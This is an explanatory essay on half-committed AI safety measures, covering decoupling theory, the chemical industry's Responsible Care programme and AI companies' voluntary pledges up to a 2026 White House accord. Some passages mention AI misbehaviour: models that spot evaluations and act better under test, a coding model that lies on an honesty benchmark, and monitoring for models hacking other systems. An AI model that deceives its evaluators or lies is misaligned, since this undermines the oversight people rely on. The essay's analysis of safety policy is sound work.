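# Half-committed AI safety measures: when they cost something, miss their goal and discredit safety work

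## What counts as a half-committed safety measure

AI safety measures are the tests, filters, rules and promises that companies and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Some go only part of the way. In 2017 New York City passed a law setting up a task force to examine how the city's automated decision systems, software that makes or informs official decisions, could harm people. The law gave the task force no meaningful authority to make city agencies or their contractors disclose anything, an objection Julia Powles raised in the *New Yorker* that year. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), a law essay on American AI policy by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, recounts her objection.

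The task force is an example of a half-committed safety measure, one that its sponsor adopts without the scope, resources or resolve that its stated goal needs. New York wanted to know what harm its software might do, but the task force it created had no power to demand answers. The worry is that such measures use up resources, fail to reduce the risk, and leave people thinking less of safety work in general.

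Many of the disputed measures come from frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They set out many of their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For instance, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the framework may require tighter security around the model and filters on its answers. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It included a promise to pause development under certain conditions, which Anthropic withdrew in 2026.

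A half-committed measure sacrifices real money, time or usefulness. It is easy to confuse with a token commitment, which is a public promise that requires little sacrifice and changes little in practice, though it may mislead people. Hartzog and colleagues find many token commitments in corporate codes of AI ethics, where companies readily promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business and don't mention the dubious tools that earn them money.

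A measure with full backing can still fail because the idea behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer spends generously on tests for dangerous capabilities and acts on every result, but its model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better during the test. Michael Dickens (2026) raises this problem in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* and thinks it is becoming more common. More commitment would not have helped that developer, because more of the same tests would still not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

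A measure can also be small without being half-committed. Dickens counts legal protection for whistleblowers as close to a free win, although he expects it to have only a small effect on the risk of human extinction. If a legislature promises to make it safer for employees to report wrongdoing and then does so, it has kept its promise.

Hartzog and colleagues define an AI half measure differently, as an action or policy "not forceful or decisive enough" to meet the individual and collective risks of AI, whatever its sponsor intended. California's Assembly Bill 302 of 2023, for example, requires the state's technology department to list high-risk automated systems and describe any steps in place against bias, but it does not require any such steps. The law is therefore a half measure against the harm that biased software can do, though it may fully achieve its own goal of producing an inventory.

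Judging a measure by its stated goal is fairer, but a sponsor can game this standard by stating a small goal. Dickens sees a similar risk in laws that would make companies follow their own safety frameworks, because a company might respond by publishing a framework that requires little of it. So a measure should be judged by the goal its sponsor announced when first asking for credit for it. If the sponsor later shrinks that goal, the change is evidence about its commitment.

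### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists of organisations call the gap between declared rules and actual results "decoupling", and have studied it for about fifty years. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and firms adopt many of their offices and procedures because society regards these as marks of a proper organisation. The procedures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But a general rule often fits a particular case badly, and following it strictly would get in the way. The organisation therefore keeps the rule officially, lets daily work depart from it, and inspects as little as possible, because inspection would document the gap. Its goals also shift from results to activities, so that, in Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients."

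Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished policy-practice decoupling, where a policy is not implemented, from means-ends decoupling. They considered the second form more common and more consequential, but argued that researchers had overlooked it and come to equate decoupling with the first.

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organisation announces a rule and does not carry it out. Strategic plans at nonprofits are an example. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these organisations, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Foundations or government contracts often required a plan as a condition of funding. Some leaders came to believe strongly in planning, while others struggled or failed to put the plan into practice because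 they lacked the will or capacity.

Means-ends decoupling occurs when an organisation carries out a rule, at a cost, but the rule does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and colleagues borrow an example from Michael Power's work on auditing. Organisations set up audit committees, hire internal auditors and answer their requests for information. The audits happen, but they can be only loosely connected to the organisation's purpose.

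An AI company shows policy-practice decoupling if it promises to test every model before release but skips the tests when a deadline approaches. If it runs every test and delays the release by a month but still misses the danger, the problem is means-ends decoupling.

Only means-ends decoupling necessarily involves spending time or money on a measure that does not work. A rule that everyone ignores can require almost nothing beyond the drafting. A rule that people follow takes up their time and budget, and Bromley and Powell list the consequences when the link between means and ends is unclear: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from core goals. Half-committed measures often show both the gap between policy and practice and the gap between means and ends. For example, a company might promise a safety team of fifty but hire ten. It leaves forty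 posts unfilled and pays ten people who may be too few for the job.

However, means-ends decoupling does not explain why a measure failed. It covers both the team of ten and the generously funded test that the model can recognise as a test. Stricter enforcement does not reliably fix the problem either. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) examines voluntary sustainability standards, the rules behind the labels on timber, fish and coffee. These standards operate in what Wijen calls an opaque field, where outsiders struggle to see what firms do, connect it with outcomes and measure the results. To stop firms from faking compliance, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But rigid rules deal poorly with complex causes and varied local conditions, and they leave firms little room for judgement. Making firms follow the rules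 more closely can therefore make the rules less effective at achieving their purpose.

Wijen's argument is conceptual, and of the studies he cites on sustainability standards, some find a positive effect, some a modest one, and some no effect or a negative one. Still, his description of opacity fits AI safety at least as well as it fits coffee, since nobody can easily count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented. A developer could follow its safety framework exactly and be no safer. Wijen thinks designers can reduce the trade-off by getting adopters to adopt the goal as their own and by allowing different rules for different settings, though he does not expect it to disappear.

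### Four questions for each case

Four questions separate a half-committed measure that backfired from the things that resemble it:

1. Was there a real cost, and who paid it?
2. Did the measure miss its stated goal?
3. Did it miss because the commitment was partial?
4. Did safety work as a whole lose credit as a result, and what is the evidence?

A safety measure may take money or staff time, delay a product, or annoy customers when a filter blocks their harmless requests. If the burden falls on a single company, it can weaken that company against its rivals, and some of the risky activity may then move to them.

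It is sometimes easy to tell whether a measure missed its goal, as when a company promises a sum and spends only a fraction of it. When the goal is to prevent a rare disaster, often nobody knows. Such a disaster is unlikely in any given year, so a year without one is weak evidence that a safeguard worked, and it is also hard to show that a safeguard failed.

The third question is whether a fuller version would have succeeded. The best evidence is a comparison with a place where someone tried the fuller version. The next best is a specific missing piece, such as a power, a budget or a deadline, that people close to the measure can link to the failure. Motives are a poor guide. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms' practices diverged from their policies in different ways and for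 different reasons, even under identical pressure. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without a plan, so a company can be half-committed even if nobody in it decided to deceive.

Lost credit is the hardest of the four to establish. It depends on shared reputation, the standing that members of an industry or movement hold in common, so that one member's failure hurts the others. Much of the criticism of weak measures describes a different harm, misplaced trust. Hartzog and colleagues object that half measures give an "illusion of protection", and Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, includes a false sense of security among his worries. Misplaced trust can turn into disillusion once the measure visibly fails, but somebody has to show that this second step happened.

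Schmied mentions that activism could lose support by polarising people against the cause. He leaves the "crying wolf" effect of failed predictions off his main list because he thinks few safety advocates now make confident predictions of doom. The list is a personal one of possibilities, and he does not measure how often any of them occurs. A commentator's forecast that trust will suffer is also weak evidence. Better evidence would be a survey taken before and after a failure, or lawmakers and customers who cite one failed measure as their reason for rejecting another.

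New York's task force shows how incomplete the answers can be. Its members presumably gave it their time, which counts as a cost. Powles attributed the failure she expected directly to its missing powers. That is the right kind of evidence for the third question, but she wrote in December 2017, before the task force had a record to judge. There is some evidence against a loss of credit. Hartzog and colleagues counted dozens of bills for AI committees, commissions and task forces that American legislators introduced in 2024 alone. The legislators either still had faith in such bodies or valued them for reasons other than results.

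### Whether weak measures lead to strong ones

A serious argument for adopting weak measures is that they may prepare the way for strong ones, in which case it matters less that they fall short by themselves. Dickens's June 2026 review is useful for weighing this argument because he favours a much stronger measure, an international ban on superintelligent AI (systems far beyond human ability) until someone can prove it safe.

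He sees several ways light regulation could help. Some rules have a small direct effect, such as when mandatory testing catches a catastrophic flaw in time. Others prepare for stricter regulation later. Regulators can't enforce a ban on certain kinds of training unless they know who has the computing hardware, and setting up a national standards body settles in advance who would be responsible for oversight. Rules that require test results to be published and protect whistleblowers make it more likely that alarming behaviour by an AI system becomes public while governments can still respond. A first law may also shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians regard as acceptable.

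The case is weakest on the Overton window. Dickens looked for evidence that small changes lead to large ones and called the results inconclusive. He could think of some weak regulations that came before strong ones and others that didn't. Even where strong rules followed, a general change in attitudes might have produced both the weak rules and the strong ones.

The most rigorous work Dickens found is psychological research on the foot-in-the-door effect, the tendency of people who have agreed to a small request to agree to a larger one later. He reports that a 1983 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence, some of it contrary to the effect. A second meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation at 0.17 even under the best conditions, or about 3 per cent of the variation in whether people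 comply. The effect required a prosocial topic and depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the mixed results to the number of psychological processes involved. Agreeing once can make people see themselves as helpful, but it can also make them feel pushed, and in some studies the small first request reduced later compliance.

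The same meta-analysis covered the opposite tactic, door-in-the-face, which opens with a large request that people will probably refuse and then retreats to a smaller one. Its correlation was 0.15, nearly the same as for starting small, though it worked only when the second request came soon after the first. These results give a campaigner hardly any reason to start small rather than big. They also come from individuals answering requests, a very different situation from a legislature deciding on a second AI bill.

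Weak rules could even reduce support for further regulation. Dickens calls this regulation fatigue, where politicians point to the rules they already have and ask why they need more. He does not think the evidence shows which effect is larger, or whether either is real. He also counts it against weak rules that advocates spend time on them when they could have campaigned for strong ones, but notes that this loss is sometimes close to zero. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state measures on AI transparency, were not competing with any stricter bill, so endorsing them took almost nothing away from work on stronger rules. He concludes that weak regulations are good and strong ones a lot better, and describes his arguments as far from definitive.

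Hartzog and colleagues are more hostile to weak measures standing alone, which they call pernicious. Their main evidence comes from privacy law, where about thirty years of giving people notices to read and "I agree" buttons to click have, in their view, done little to protect anyone. That history shows that a weak approach can last for decades without becoming a strong one, but not that strong privacy law would have arrived sooner without it. They also object that a rule can legitimise what it regulates. A Maryland law on police use of facial recognition, for example, may contain real limits, but passing it also meant accepting that the police would use the technology.

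Despite its title, the essay supports some small steps. It describes transparency rules and work against bias as "foundational and stackable" half measures, worth having so long as lawmakers build on them. It classes companies' self-imposed codes of ethics as ineffective because no outside body can enforce them. It also classes most study committees as ineffective. The one exception is Connecticut's AI working group, which helped produce Senate Bill 2, a bill to regulate high-risk AI systems. The bill passed the state Senate in April 2024 but did not become law.

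A weak measure can fairly be called a first step if it leaves behind something a stronger one could use, such as information, an office or a legal power. This test is more useful than a general rule about whether small steps lead to large ones. Meyer and Rowan also allow for a less tangible effect. Public displays of commitment can bind an organisation's own staff to act in good faith, so a ceremonial policy may still influence their work out of public view.

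Safety frameworks fall between the two classes. Dickens thinks a legal duty to publish them would let governments and the public press for better ones, but he counts it as only a minor win because most frontier developers already publish one. He considers the existing frameworks woefully inadequate to prevent extinction and expects companies to drop them when they become inconvenient. Hartzog and colleagues' reasoning implies that a framework belongs with the ethics codes if only the company that wrote it can enforce it, and becomes something to build on once a regulator can hold the company to it.

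## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental rules that the main American chemical trade association adopted for its members in 1989. Researchers have since compared pollution and accidents over more than a decade at members' plants and other companies' plants. The programme is a useful first case because no AI commitment has yet allowed such a comparison.

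### Bhopal and shared reputation

On 3 December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes how the disaster became a crisis for companies that had no part in it. Insurers grew wary of any business that handled chemicals, even if its operations posed no hazard to the public. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled learning that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another firm's accident.

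Chemical companies shared a reputation, which King, Lenox and Barnett called a "reputation commons" in a 2002 chapter, by analogy with a fishery that many boats share. Outsiders can't see how carefully each company runs its plants, so they judge it partly by what they learn about similar ones. A firm that spends less on safety keeps all the savings, but if something goes wrong, its competitors bear some of the damage. Governments sometimes spread the burden deliberately. When American officials could not tell which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up.

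Barnett and King looked for this effect in share prices. For 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, they measured how far the shares of other firms with chemical operations departed from their expected value over the following five days. An accident at one company hurt the other firms' shares more after Bhopal than before.

The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry also fell, from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to figures in King and Lenox (2000), *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. No company could repair its reputation alone, so the larger ones turned to their trade association. Jennifer Nash, who has studied codes like Responsible Care across American trade associations, finds them only in industries that citizens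 and government regard as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care. Its roughly 180 member firms made most of the industry's output. They accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing a total of more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency response, worker safety and pollution.

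The codes listed what companies had to do but set no results for them to reach. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy allowed it to expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. The association's board was also made up of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. The association instead relied on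 what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", holding meetings where a lagging company would be embarrassed in front of its peers.

A company with a bad record has several reasons to join such a scheme. Regulators and campaigners are more likely to target such a company, and after an accident it can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders can't measure performance, membership also makes it look much like the more careful members. A more respectable motive is that a poor performer has the most to learn from others. Big, careful companies like DuPont join because the industry's reputation matters so much to them that improving it can be worthwhile even if other members do nothing.

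### The effect on pollution

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

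Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved their scores more slowly. The difference in pace was small, about a twentieth of the typical spread between firms each year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

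Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years, so almost any member could truthfully report progress. Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The American Chemistry Council still publicises members' gains, such as a 6 per cent cut in hazardous air pollutants in its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*. A figure for members alone can't separate the programme's effect from the general trend. King and Lenox found that non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. They suggest, as one explanation, that the programme turned critics' attention towards companies outside it.

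A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead, because companies chose whether to belong. The programme would look worse than it was if firms that found pollution hard to cut were keener to join, and better if firms that were about to clean up anyway were keener. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by using influences on membership that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. The pressure makes membership more attractive to the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana, but does not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. Comparing plants on differences in membership that come from such outside influences tests the programme more fairly. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread cheaply between a company's plants, and their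 statistical checks found no sign that this assumption was wrong.

Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds no reduction in pollution per employee. The plausible range for the average effect ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The version they published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. The size of the effect depends on the sample and the method, but none of these results suggests that the programme reduced pollution, and there is a serious possibility that it increased pollution.

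It is less certain that bad performers joined for cover. In the working paper, the programme looked worse before the correction than after it, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger take as a sign that companies with more difficulty cutting pollution tended to join. But most members never made a separate decision to join Responsible Care, because they already belonged to the association and its new rules came with membership, along with lobbying and other services. The association had 126 member firms in 1988, the year before the programme began, according to the working paper, and 130 in 1990, according to King and Lenox. Firms that joined later were also dirtier than outsiders, but King and Lenox saw no rush of dirty companies to join.

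### The effect on accidents

Bhopal was an accident, so accidents are arguably a better test of the programme than routine emissions, and the evidence on them is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

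Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. But members also ran bigger and more hazardous plants, so the researchers again looked for an outside influence on membership. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that fell under separate federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that already had to cut those emissions gave up less by joining, and the equipment for cutting them has little to do with preventing explosions or falls. They estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

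That figure is probably too high to take literally. It implies that, without Responsible Care, members would have had accidents nearly four times as often as non-members did. It is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods still suggest that the programme reduced accidents, though, and even the smaller reduction would be worthwhile.

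Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents raise a company's liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them by being more careful. A chief executive who must sign a safety report and face other chief executives at regional meetings has a reason to be more careful. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and where no law limits the pollutant, the company may get no return on that spending. On this account, voluntary rules work best when they push companies to do what was already in their interest.

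### What outside audits changed

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needed penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The association later moved partly in this direction by making third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test whether a stricter version of the programme did better.

Studies have so far found no sign that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents at Responsible Care plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the programme introduced certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no detectable effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed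 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

The results do not rule out a small effect, but they suggest that the lack of an auditor was not Responsible Care's only problem. If a code requires a pollution programme but sets no target, an auditor can confirm that the programme exists even if emissions do not change.

### The four questions

Members gave thousands of plant tours and spent staff time on the codes, and their association spent millions on advertising. A group of large companies bore this burden together, so it did little to put any one of them at a disadvantage against the others. Non-members stood to gain from a better reputation for the industry but contributed nothing towards it.

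The programme's stated aims were to improve members' environmental and safety performance and the public's perception of them. It failed to improve members' performance on pollution but may have improved it on accidents. Where companies did follow the codes, the pollution result looks like means-ends decoupling, in which practices are carried out but don't achieve their goal. However, the annual self-assessments don't reliably show how many companies followed the codes.

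Partial commitment is a likely cause of the failure on pollution, though the evidence is mixed. The best comparison with a more fully committed programme comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, in a 1994 book that King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. A regulator backed the institute, which twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not explain the whole difference. The certification studies show that adding one missing piece, an outside check, was not enough.

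There is little sign that the programme discredited safety work. Critics in Britain used its tenth anniversary to call for stronger regulation, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). In the United States, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a campaign group, attacked the programme in *Irresponsible Care*, using accident reports from 1990 to 2003. But chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and the national commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill recommended that offshore drillers copy it. The programme also seems to have reassured investors. Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did less damage to the others' share prices once the programme existed. Fading memories of Bhopal could explain some of that, but Barnett and King also found signs that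 members' accidents in particular did less harm to the rest of the industry. The programme seems to have protected the industry's shared reputation without making its members cleaner, so it probably led people to trust the industry too much rather than to distrust safety work.

Much of this evidence has no counterpart in AI. The chemical studies measured pounds of listed chemicals, which a federal law required factories to report. AI has no agreed measure of harm, and scores for how well companies kept their White House commitments measure conduct instead. In 2000, King and Lenox already thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI also has too few developers to provide hundreds of non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a voluntary programme at about the same time,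 which makes its effect hard to isolate.

Voluntary rules could also work better in AI than they did in chemicals because there are few developers. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the common good enough to pay more than their share of its cost. A leading AI company might therefore protect the industry's reputation by keeping an expensive promise while its rivals did less, though it would then bear a competitive disadvantage that Responsible Care spread across its members.

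## Pledges to governments and OpenAI's compute pledge

Members of Responsible Care spent money and staff time on it. AI companies' safety promises to governments since 2023 have required less, because most don't specify how much work a company must do or set a penalty for doing none. OpenAI made a more demanding promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. All of these promises let a company take credit for a safety measure before putting resources into it.

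### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, with outside experts as well as staff
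2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
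8. support AI that addresses large problems such as climate change and cancer

The wording left companies a lot of room. Under the seventh commitment, for example, they agreed to advance privacy and protect children, with no standard for judging whether they had done either. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind the frontier might have had no model it applied to. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The White House never set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

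Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the most thorough check two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports.

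The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. (A table in the same paper puts this average at 23 per cent, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their weights, since doing so would help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept these points but note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests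 that others could disclose more without weakening their security.

High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models to watermark. All 16 received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven had evidence that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53 per cent could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how far companies kept their word.

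The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem made Responsible Care hard to judge, and here there is no comparison group of similar companies that didn't sign. Some promises required no sacrifice, such as describing what a model can do, which every company did and would want to do anyway to attract customers.

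### The Seoul commitments and xAI's honesty threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list overlapped with the White House one but added developers such as xAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The companies' main promise, to publish safety frameworks and follow them, was more specific than most of the earlier ones.

Many signatories did publish frameworks. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 frontier companies that issued or updated one in 2025, though those 12 may not match the list of signatories. The report also found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess compliance. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI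 companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them.

xAI provides the simplest test, because it set itself a number. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself for meeting the Seoul commitments. In Gallagher's account, it barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

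The threshold was already lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and pass. xAI might have had a reasonable case for treating coding models differently, but it would have been more convincing as part of the framework than as a defence of a model over the limit. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. The threshold may have pushed xAI to make that model more honest, or xAI may have done just enough to pass, and one result isn't enough to tell which.

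Gallagher describes two further disputes from February 2026, both harder to judge. In one, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework.

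Google's dispute concerned an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson at first said the earlier evaluations still applied because the underlying model was the same, then added that Google had done more tests before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but not proven.

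The Midas Project exists to find such breaches, so its cases are not a fair sample of how often companies follow their frameworks. They do show that keeping a promise can require sacrifices that making it did not. xAI gave up nothing when it adopted its threshold in August 2025, but keeping to it a week later would have meant holding back a product or taking time to retrain it. No independent body could decide whether xAI, OpenAI or Google had interpreted its own rules correctly, so each company decided for itself and released its model.

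### Weakened promises to pause

Some companies changed their rules before following them became burdensome. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the four had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's withdrawal, in its revised 2026 RSP, was the most prominent.

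The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. They also used a survey that five companies completed and to which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.

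Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises developers of open models, which customers can download and modify. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls their own work requires, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that his organisation had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without a reply. Mistral's silence explains some gaps in its record, but Tegmark's answer does not address its argument about open models.

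Mistral's objection does little to weaken the finding about pauses, which concerns four other companies. Anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new versions of the published policies, so it depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do. The reviewers' broader claim, that the changes have undermined safety frameworks across the industry, is a judgement by people who already wanted stronger rules. The similar changes at four companies are equally consistent with one company's retreat encouraging the next and with all four responding to the same competition.

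### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
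- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not specify what an auditor must test.

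The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by adding independent checks of whether a company keeps its word. But the auditors report to the company's own board, whereas Wang and colleagues had recommended that the public be able to verify such promises. The auditors will also need clearer standards than Responsible Care gave its certifiers, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop them.

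The administration has since tried to put the accord into practice. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said after the first meeting that the group had set out a protocol for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group is also considering whether to legally require developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. One reason is that Anthropic's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests.

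Officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, but they are for setting up the process, and a company could meet all of them without making its models any safer.

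### OpenAI's promise of computing power

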